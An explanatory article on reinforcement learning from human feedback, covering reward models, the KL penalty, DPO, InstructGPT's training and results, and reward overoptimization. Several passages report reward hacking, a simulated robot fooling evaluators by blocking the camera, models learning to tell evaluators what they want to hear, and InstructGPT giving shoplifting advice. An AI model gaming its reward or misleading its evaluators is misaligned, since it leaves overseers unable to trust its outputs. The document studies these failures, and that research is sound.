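# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: training a smaller model on human judgments to coach a larger one

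## How a model trained on human judgments trains another model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People compare a limited number of the system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer. A separate model learns to predict those preferences and gives each output a score. The system then learns to produce outputs that score highly, training on far more of them than any team of people could read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2-Chat.

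The policy is the model being trained, and it writes answers that the reward model scores. The reward model is the standard example of a trainer model, meaning any model that has learned from human judgments and supplies the training signal for another model. It is often smaller than the policy, sometimes much smaller. Much of the interest in RLHF as a tool for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) concerns whether this method still works when the policy is more capable than whatever trains it.

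### Why people cannot score every answer

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned higher rewards become more likely. The reward is easy to supply when a task comes with a score, as an arcade game does, but many tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a formula that measures how clean the table is from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted.

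A person could watch the robot and supply the number directly, but systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to sit through all of it. Language models pose the same problem. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that a mid-sized language model can grade answers to medical questions in about half a second each on one chip, or some 14 hours for 96,000 answers. A person who spent one minute on each answer would need 1,600 hours.

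Christiano and colleagues instead had the person train a reward model, which then did the scoring. Their best-known demonstration is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot began with random movements. From time to time the software picked two clips of its behavior, each lasting one to two seconds, and a person marked the one that looked more like a backflip. The software fitted the reward model, a neural network, to the choices collected so far. The robot's policy trained on the predicted reward, and its new attempts supplied the next clips. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could repeatedly flip and land upright.

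The person spent less than an hour comparing clips, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work. The 900 pairs of clips contain between thirty minutes and an hour of footage, so the person saw about one percent of what the robot did, and the reward model judged the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the method reduced the overall amount of human interaction by roughly a factor of a thousand. The researchers also wrote a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

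The researchers had to keep collecting human comparisons while the policy learned. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model captured part of the true reward and the policy optimized that part. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they repeated the same rally over and over. This problem has persisted in RLHF because a reward model is reliable on the kind of behavior people have judged, and training moves the policy away from that behavior.

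### The three steps for a language model

Researchers applied the scheme to language models with few changes. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early attempt on a model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The model learned to continue text in a given style from about 5,000 human labels, while summarization took 60,000. InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system, made a three-step version of the procedure standard. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the procedure's mathematics in the form that most later work uses.

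Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts. Developers then train a language model, which has so far only learned to continue text, to imitate these answers. They keep a frozen copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, to measure how far later training moves the policy away from it.

Developers then collect training data for the reward model by having the fine-tuned model write two answers to the same prompt and a person pick the better one. The reward model is usually a converted language model. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that developers add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that preferred answers get higher numbers than rejected ones.

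In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores the answers, so nobody needs to read them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). Developers often then repeat the process with new human comparisons of the updated policy's answers.

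### How a comparison becomes a score

People supply choices, and the reward model has to supply numbers. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person will prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

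The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons they have collected:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

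Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes the scores together almost three times as hard as it would have pushed them apart if the person had chosen A.

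The prediction and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result. The gap reflects how often people prefer A, not how much better A is. If 100 people saw this pair and 73 of them chose A, a gap of about 1 would fit their choices best, whether A was slightly better in a way most people notice or much better in a way that a quarter of them missed. This much disagreement is normal. Casper and colleagues report that in three early language-model projects, labelers agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time.

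Casper and colleagues use a small example to show that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose people always value answers of type A at 1. They value answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook their merit in the other 60% and value them at 0. B is worth 4 on average, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly will score A higher.

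### How far the score may move the policy

If the policy trained on the score alone, it would drift toward whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained this way often learned to produce nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, training tries to maximize

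average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is calculated by dividing the policy's probability for an answer by the reference model's, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over the policy's own answers. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is β times this divergence. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

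This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A and B again have rewards of 1.2 and 0.2. If the reference model writes each of them half the time and β is 0.5, the solution favors A by a factor of e^(1/0.5) = e² ≈ 7.39, because the rewards differ by 1. The best policy therefore writes A about 88% of the time and B about 12%. Calculating the objective for this policy and two other policies shows why this one is best.

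| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Reward minus 0.5 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% (no change) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| A 88%, B 12% | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| A 100%, B 0% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

A policy that always wrote A would get the most reward, but the penalty, weighted by β, would be too large for it to be the best policy. With β at 2, the best policy would write A only 62% of the time, and with β at 0.1, it would write A in all but about one of every 22,000 answers.

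The same formula shows how a mistake in the reward model spreads to the policy. If the reference model writes a strange answer once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 5 points above everything else, the best policy with β at 0.5 writes that answer about 2% of the time. With β at 0.25, it does so 99.8% of the time. Labelers have probably never seen such an answer, so their comparisons contain nothing to correct the score. Overoptimization is training past the point where real quality starts to fall while the score keeps rising. The KL penalty delays this but doesn't remove the reward model's mistakes that cause it.

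Training only approximates the exact solution because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt and rescale the probabilities. Instead, the algorithm samples answers from the policy, subtracts the penalty from each answer's score, and adjusts the probabilities slightly based on the results.

### Three senses of a smaller trainer

The reward model can have fewer parameters than the policy it trains. In the classic case, InstructGPT, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. A small reward model is practical because it has to run on every answer the policy writes during training, but the method doesn't require one. For Nemotron 3 Super, a 2026 language model with 120 billion parameters, NVIDIA used a reward model with 235 billion.

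Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model is capable enough to train another. Plesner and colleagues compared language models as graders of answers to difficult medical questions, and checked their grades against those of three leading models. Gemma 4 26B and LFM2 24B are nearly the same size, but on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma reached 0.76 and LFM2 only 0.54. When the researchers used LFM2 to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, the policy ended up performing well below where it had started. LFM2 was too weak a trainer even though it was about fourteen times larger than the policy.

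Even a large and capable trainer can have less information than the policy. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to evaluators who saw only a flat picture. Adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues solved that particular problem. A larger reward model would not have solved it, because the labels recorded what people could see. Something similar can happen in text when the policy has read a long file or run a program and the judge sees only the policy's report. A judge can also have information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer, and can then grade well even if it is quite weak in other respects.

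One of the three is often present without the others, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. For example, a reward model with a thirtieth of the policy's parameters can train it to be polite, but this is little evidence that people can train a system that understands a subject better than they do.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

A weaker trainer is useful only if it can recognize good behavior that it could not produce. In the backflip example, the person comparing clips did this without knowing how to move Hopper's joints, and needed only a few seconds per pair. Christiano and colleagues explicitly aimed to solve tasks in which people can recognize the desired behavior without being able to demonstrate it. There is also some reason to expect the same of models, because a policy has to get hundreds of words right in sequence, while a reward model only has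 to rank finished answers.

It remains an assumption about the task, and it does not hold everywhere. In the same 2017 experiments, the policy trained with human feedback on the game Qbert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. In OpenAI's 2019 work on summarization, the researchers asked labelers only to ensure accuracy, but the labelers came to prefer sentences copied whole from the source, which are about the easiest kind to check, and the models learned to copy.

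Training also makes the reward model's task harder, because throughout the last step it must rank answers that an optimization process has selected for ranking well, rather than answers somebody wrote in good faith. The reward model has learned what people approve of, which is usually close to what is good for them but not the same, and the policy gains wherever the two differ. A more capable policy should find more of these differences. Casper and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which reward hacking, getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, became more likely as the trained system became more capable.

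So whether judging is easy has to be established for each task. The case that it is easy is strong for a program with good tests, but much weaker for long medical advice or a research plan whose flaws would take months to show.

### Direct preference optimization and checkable answers

Developers in 2026 have two well-established ways to train a language model without a separate reward model. One of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows from the exact solution above, which gives the best policy in terms of the rewards and the reference model. Rearranging that formula gives the rewards in terms of the policy and the reference model. The reward of an answer equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

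The worked example can serve as a check. The policy raised A from 50% to 88%, which gives 0.5 × log(0.88/0.50), or about 0.28. It lowered B from 50% to 12%, which gives about −0.72. The difference is 1, exactly the gap in reward that produced this policy. Since the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on such gaps, the constant cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues could put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to stand:

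loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Here π is the policy's probability for an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Training on this loss needs only the comparisons and these probabilities, so there is no need to fit a reward model or repeatedly generate and score answers. In the DPO paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better.

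DPO removes the separate trainer model, but a person or a model still has to label the comparisons. Lambert says in *Lecture 6*, part of a 2026 course, that the labeler is now most often a strong language model. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it cannot correct habits that appear only during training. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops faster. Lambert concludes that DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers mostly use other methods.

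The larger change has been reinforcement learning on checkable answers, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program supplies the reward by running tests on code or comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with showing that such rewards alone can bring out step-by-step reasoning and self-checking. Developers who train this way often drop the KL penalty. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, agrees with the usual explanation that the policy has less to exploit by moving far from its starting model, because a checker, unlike a reward model, is not a rough approximation of the truth.

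Most tasks people give a language model have no answer key. Developers have extended the approach to such tasks with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one, so training again depends on a fallible judge. Plesner and colleagues tested judges of this kind in 2026, with fairly encouraging results for inexpensive ones. Averaged over medical, legal and financial questions, training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B as judge produced 95% of the improvement achieved with the best judge in each comparison. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and the leading models used to grade it as a judge were also the standard for the final scores, so the experiments would not reveal a blind spot shared by all of these judges.

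RLHF in its original form has become one stage among several. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from a single pipeline in 2022 to recipes that train many specialist models and merge them into one. In the accompanying podcast, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. RLHF now tends to come last, as in the training guide for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super*, where it follows training on problems with checkable answers and then on software engineering. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a similar order for a smaller model, and the use of a large generative reward model (a language model that writes out a verdict instead of only emitting a number) to improve performance in conversation. Timbers says the RLHF stage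 brought Nemotron 3 Super very large gains, and suspects that the method has declined elsewhere as much because of fashion as because of careful testing.

### Where the procedure can fail

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model, or the policy. They also marked each problem as tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, or as fundamental if a full solution would need a different method or other safeguards alongside RLHF.

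"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies tired, careless or biased labelers as a tractable problem. It classifies two other problems as fundamental: people cannot judge hard tasks well, and a policy can mislead them.

A reward model can misjudge answers even when every label is right, because many scoring functions fit the same comparisons and some of them rely on features that just happened to accompany good answers. It also combines many people's preferences into one number, which favors the majority when they disagree. Casper and colleagues regard both problems as fundamental, along with reward hacking.

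A policy can learn the wrong goal even if the reward is correct throughout training. If two goals earn the same reward on every training example, the reward does not determine which one the policy learns, and the difference may appear only when the policy is used. The survey cites a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the reward mechanism instead of the intended goal.

The survey also describes problems that belong to no single step, because the reward model and the policy affect each other. A reward model tends to be inaccurate on answers unlike those it learned from, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Developers usually collect new comparisons as the policy changes, as in the backflip example, but they have to decide how often. If they collect them too early, they waste labels, and if they wait too long, the policy has already moved to answers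 for which the scores are unreliable.

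## InstructGPT: a 6-billion-parameter reward model trains a 175-billion-parameter model

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made from GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. GPT-3 could continue almost any text but often failed to do what the user wanted. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to fix this. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

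In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the service through which other companies use its models. According to the announcement, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the deployed versions learned from the same human feedback by a slightly different method. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later clarification that, of two models in the family, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a reward model only for text-davinci-003. It made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The results below therefore apply to the research models, which were closely related to the ones customers used but not identical.

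### What people labeled

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The project took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Each training stage had its own set of prompts, and people did less work per prompt at each successive stage.

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
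| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of the ranking prompts and all of the reinforcement learning prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on a test page. Almost half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and others asked for facts or ideas. One typical prompt asked for five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career. More than 96% of the data was in English.

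Ranking K answers at once yields K × (K − 1) / 2 pairwise comparisons, so 4 answers give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. All the rankings together contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, including ties, which the researchers dropped.

These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate judgments. Usually only one contractor ranked the answers to a prompt, and a contractor who misunderstood the prompt could get all 36 pairs wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the peculiarities of its training examples and predicted new ones worse. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so one pass repeated it many times. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model then processed each answer only once and predicted new comparisons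 much better.

### How many answers the reward model scored

During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote 256,000 answers per run, or about eight for each prompt. The labelers had ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 answers, so in a single run the reward model scored only 0.9 to 1.9 answers for each one people had ranked. That ratio was far higher in the backflip experiment, where the person saw about one percent of the robot's behavior.

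The researchers got more out of the labels by reusing the reward model to train six main policies (three sizes, each with two versions of the procedure). These policies generated about 1.5 million answers, or 5 to 12 for each answer people had ranked, and trial runs with other settings added more. Training also required immediate scores because the policy changed after each batch of 512 answers. Without the reward model, people would have had to judge 500 batches in sequence for every run.

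Longer training would have increased the ratio, but in tests with the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the researchers did not find it helpful to train on more than 256,000 answers. Doubling that number lowered scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks.

The whole procedure took far less computation than training GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), and reinforcement learning took 60. Together that is about 1.8% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used for GPT-3's original training.

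### Why OpenAI used a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models because this saved a lot of computation. Another reason was that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable as a starting point for the value function.

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, uses another model alongside the reward model, called the value function. The reward model gives one score to a complete answer, but PPO has to adjust the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word). The value function helps PPO estimate how much each token contributed to the score. At each point in an unfinished answer, it predicts the score that the policy's finished answer will get. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a learned baseline against which the algorithm compares the result.

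A baseline is necessary because some prompts are easier than others. Suppose the policy's answers to one prompt usually score about 3, and its answers to another usually score about −1. An answer that scores 2 is worse than usual for the first prompt, while one that scores −0.5 is better than usual for the second. Training should make the answer that scored −0.5 more likely and the one that scored 2 less likely, which requires an estimate of the usual score for each prompt.

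The same comparison assigns credit within an answer. In the simplest version, without the KL penalty, a token's credit is the final score minus the value predicted just before that token. If the value function predicts 1.0 before the answer starts and 1.8 after a good opening sentence, and the finished answer scores 2.0, the first token gets a credit of 1.0 and the token after the opening sentence gets 0.2. Most of the credit goes to the opening because that is where the predicted score rose most.

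The reward model stays fixed during this stage, while the value function keeps learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a fixed reward model gives the policy a stable objective, while the expected score changes as the policy improves. But *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, found that standard value functions fail to track how values change.

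OpenAI started the value function as a copy of the reward model, since both turn text into a predicted score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarization, notes that this can greatly improve the policy's first updates. However, a badly trained reward model also gives the value function a bad start. Because the value function was a copy, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model reduced the computing needed for both. Training the largest policy already required two models with 175 billion parameters, the policy and the frozen reference model. A reward model and value function of the same size would have raised that to four.

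OpenAI gave up some accuracy for these savings. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could potentially reach a lower loss on new comparisons, meaning they would predict people's choices better. But in preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained reliably under a wide range of settings and produced equally strong policies. This is good evidence that a small reward model was enough for InstructGPT, though later developers with other tasks and more computing power chose differently.

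### What labelers preferred

In the main test, labelers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of instructions being followed, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT to this version 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

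These figures combine the effects of the reward model and the demonstrations. The reward model's contribution is clearer from a comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had fine-tuned only on demonstrations. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

The test prompts might have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. They also hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did.

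InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness were clearer where people could easily check the answer. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A labeler can spot such errors by comparing the answer with the prompt. The evidence is weaker for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. However, in their detailed results they call the improvement in human ratings small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

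The automatic scores on TruthfulQA looked much better, with the share of truthful and informative answers rising from 25% for GPT-3 to 69% for the largest InstructGPT model. These scores came from language models trained to judge answers, and the paper's acknowledgments thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated the gains. The judging models scored InstructGPT's answers too highly, and InstructGPT had itself been trained using scores from a reward model. People noticed the problem only because they had also rated the answers.

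InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the models were instructed to respond respectfully. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When researchers requested biased and offensive text, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. RLHF had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

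### Losses on standard benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the policy worse at some things GPT-3 could do. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the continuation of a passage that makes sense. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
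|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. The researchers also trained the policy to predict eight pieces of text from GPT-3's original training data for each answer it wrote during reinforcement learning. This roughly doubled the training time but recovered most of the losses, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. Without the worked examples, InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on the two reading benchmarks and on translation.

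A stronger KL penalty could not replace the pretraining mix. When the researchers raised the penalty to 100 times its normal value on the smallest policy, the losses in skill remained and the reward fell sharply. The reward model scored answers to customers' requests, so skills that OpenAI cared about but these requests seldom exercised could decline without lowering the reward. The pretraining mix protected those skills by adding a second training signal that did not depend on the labelers.

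OpenAI calls such losses an alignment tax, because developers may avoid a safety method that makes their models less capable. Some customers also found InstructGPT much less creative than the original models, a loss OpenAI had not noticed in its tests on public benchmarks.

### How much the labelers agreed

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about which answer was better 72.6% of the time. The second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Labelers disagreed partly because the answers to a prompt often came from the same model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) notes that most preferences in this kind of data are weak.

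Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict a single person's choice. The limit depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons. In one extreme case, people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. A perfect predictor is then always right about the clear pairs and right half the time about the others, which gives the same 72.6% as two labelers achieve with each other. In the opposite case, every pair has the same probability p that a labeler picks the more popular answer. Two labelers agree if both pick it or both reject it, so

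p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726, which gives p ≈ 0.84

A perfect predictor would always name the more popular answer and be right 84% of the time. The highest possible accuracy in predicting the choices of labelers like these is therefore between about 73% and 84%.

OpenAI's reward models predicted new choices by the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy. When the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, accuracy fell only to 69.6%, so the models also worked for labelers they had not learned from. The reward model was either close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement figures. OpenAI thought a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, which suggests there was at least some room for improvement.

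A reward model that is wrong about more than a quarter of choices can still be useful for training, because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training data. Even with many answers swapped, reward models ranked answers about as well as before, though their predictions moved closer to 50%. But in a study of summaries, *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that a reward model improved more slowly when it learned only from comparisons on which people disagreed, and that a mix of clear and disputed comparisons gave the best accuracy.

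Mistakes that labelers share do not cancel out. If every labeler overlooks the same false claim, they agree perfectly, and a reward model that also overlooks it predicts their choices perfectly. Shared mistakes can raise both the agreement between labelers and the reward model's accuracy, so neither measures whether the labels are right.

Pooling everyone's choices also hides why a result is close. A small gap in score could mean that nobody cares which answer wins or that two groups strongly prefer opposite answers, and the policy gets the same training signal either way. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish unanimous preferences from evenly split ones, but this goes too far, since an even split produces a smaller gap.

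### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the model with a particular group of people, not with human values in general. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

OpenAI limited how far the labelers could follow their own tastes. It chose them partly for how well their rankings agreed with its researchers' rankings, gave them detailed written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the result by supplying prompts, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The labelers could not see where a customer would use an answer, so they had to guess what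 the customer wanted.

InstructGPT tends to hedge too much, probably because of the instructions given to its labelers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors that might matter. The researchers had told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that the reward model learned from these judgments to favor hedging in general, so training the policy with it led to excessive hedging.

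In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), outside researchers Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 US opinion survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans, scoring the match from 0 to 1. The original GPT-3 model matched very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774) almost equally well. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, matched both less well, but it was closer to liberals (0.721) than to very conservative people (0.661). It also tended to give a group's most common opinion almost every time; for example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. In general, models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans than the original models were.

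It is unclear what caused this change. It could have been the instructions, the selection of labelers, or associations that GPT-3 already had between politeness and certain opinions. The model cannot simply have copied its labelers' views on US politics, because few of the surveyed contractors were American. Santurkar and colleagues caution against treating a perfect match with the US public as the goal.

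Some critics question whether the labels measure preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the procedure assumes each person has a preference about an answer and that the labeling task captures it. That assumption is more plausible for a recipe than for a moral question the labeler has never thought about. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which the choice of raters, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement changed how the trained model behaved.

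### Helpfulness in training, truthfulness in evaluation

OpenAI asked its labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing the training data. In the final evaluations, it asked them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. The researchers put helpfulness first in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

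The reward model therefore learned a standard that its developers did not fully endorse. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with a list of loosely similar questions, while InstructGPT gave practical advice, which met the training standard. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it usually follows instructions even when this could cause harm.

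The change of standard makes the 85% result somewhat more convincing, since the labelers were no longer applying exactly the rule that the reward model had learned. But it was a mild test, because the most helpful answer to most requests is also truthful and harmless. Only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content. A high average preference is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles the few prompts where the two standards conflict.

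### Tasks that people could still judge

InstructGPT shows that a small reward model can change the behavior of a much larger policy in ways people like. This approach probably worked because the policy needed little new knowledge. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but were hard to bring out with prompts. The reward model only had to recognize an answer that did what the prompt asked.

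The change also extended beyond what people had labeled. InstructGPT wrote the French story about the frog and could answer questions about computer code, although code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of its training data. Ouyang and colleagues find this promising because people cannot supervise every task a model performs. But they did not measure the effect, and they picked the prompts to illustrate it. The model also made mistakes in these areas, such as replying to a Swedish request mostly in English.

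The reward model was much smaller than the policy it trained, but people understood most of the tasks at least as well as the policy did. They could supply good labels and check the finished model, which is how OpenAI knew that the small reward model had worked. OpenAI acknowledged that most tasks on its API were not very hard for people to supervise, and it did not expect RLHF to be sufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence. It warned that more capable models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear instead of the truth.

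OpenAI also made the labelers' task easier by telling them to skip prompts that were very unclear and, generally, those that required expertise they lacked. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the cases in which the policy's answers might have drawn on knowledge the labeler didn't have.

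## Gao and colleagues: how far a model can be trained against a small reward model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on 256,000 answers per run and found no benefit in going further. Its researchers had already learned from an earlier project that more training against a reward model can do harm. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could trust the reward model, they trained a range of policies against an early version of it. Each policy had a different KL penalty, so some stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with the ones the posters had written themselves.

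Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a 28-year-old man had asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. One over-trained summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand for a change of policy. The best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones, so higher scores than that were a warning sign.

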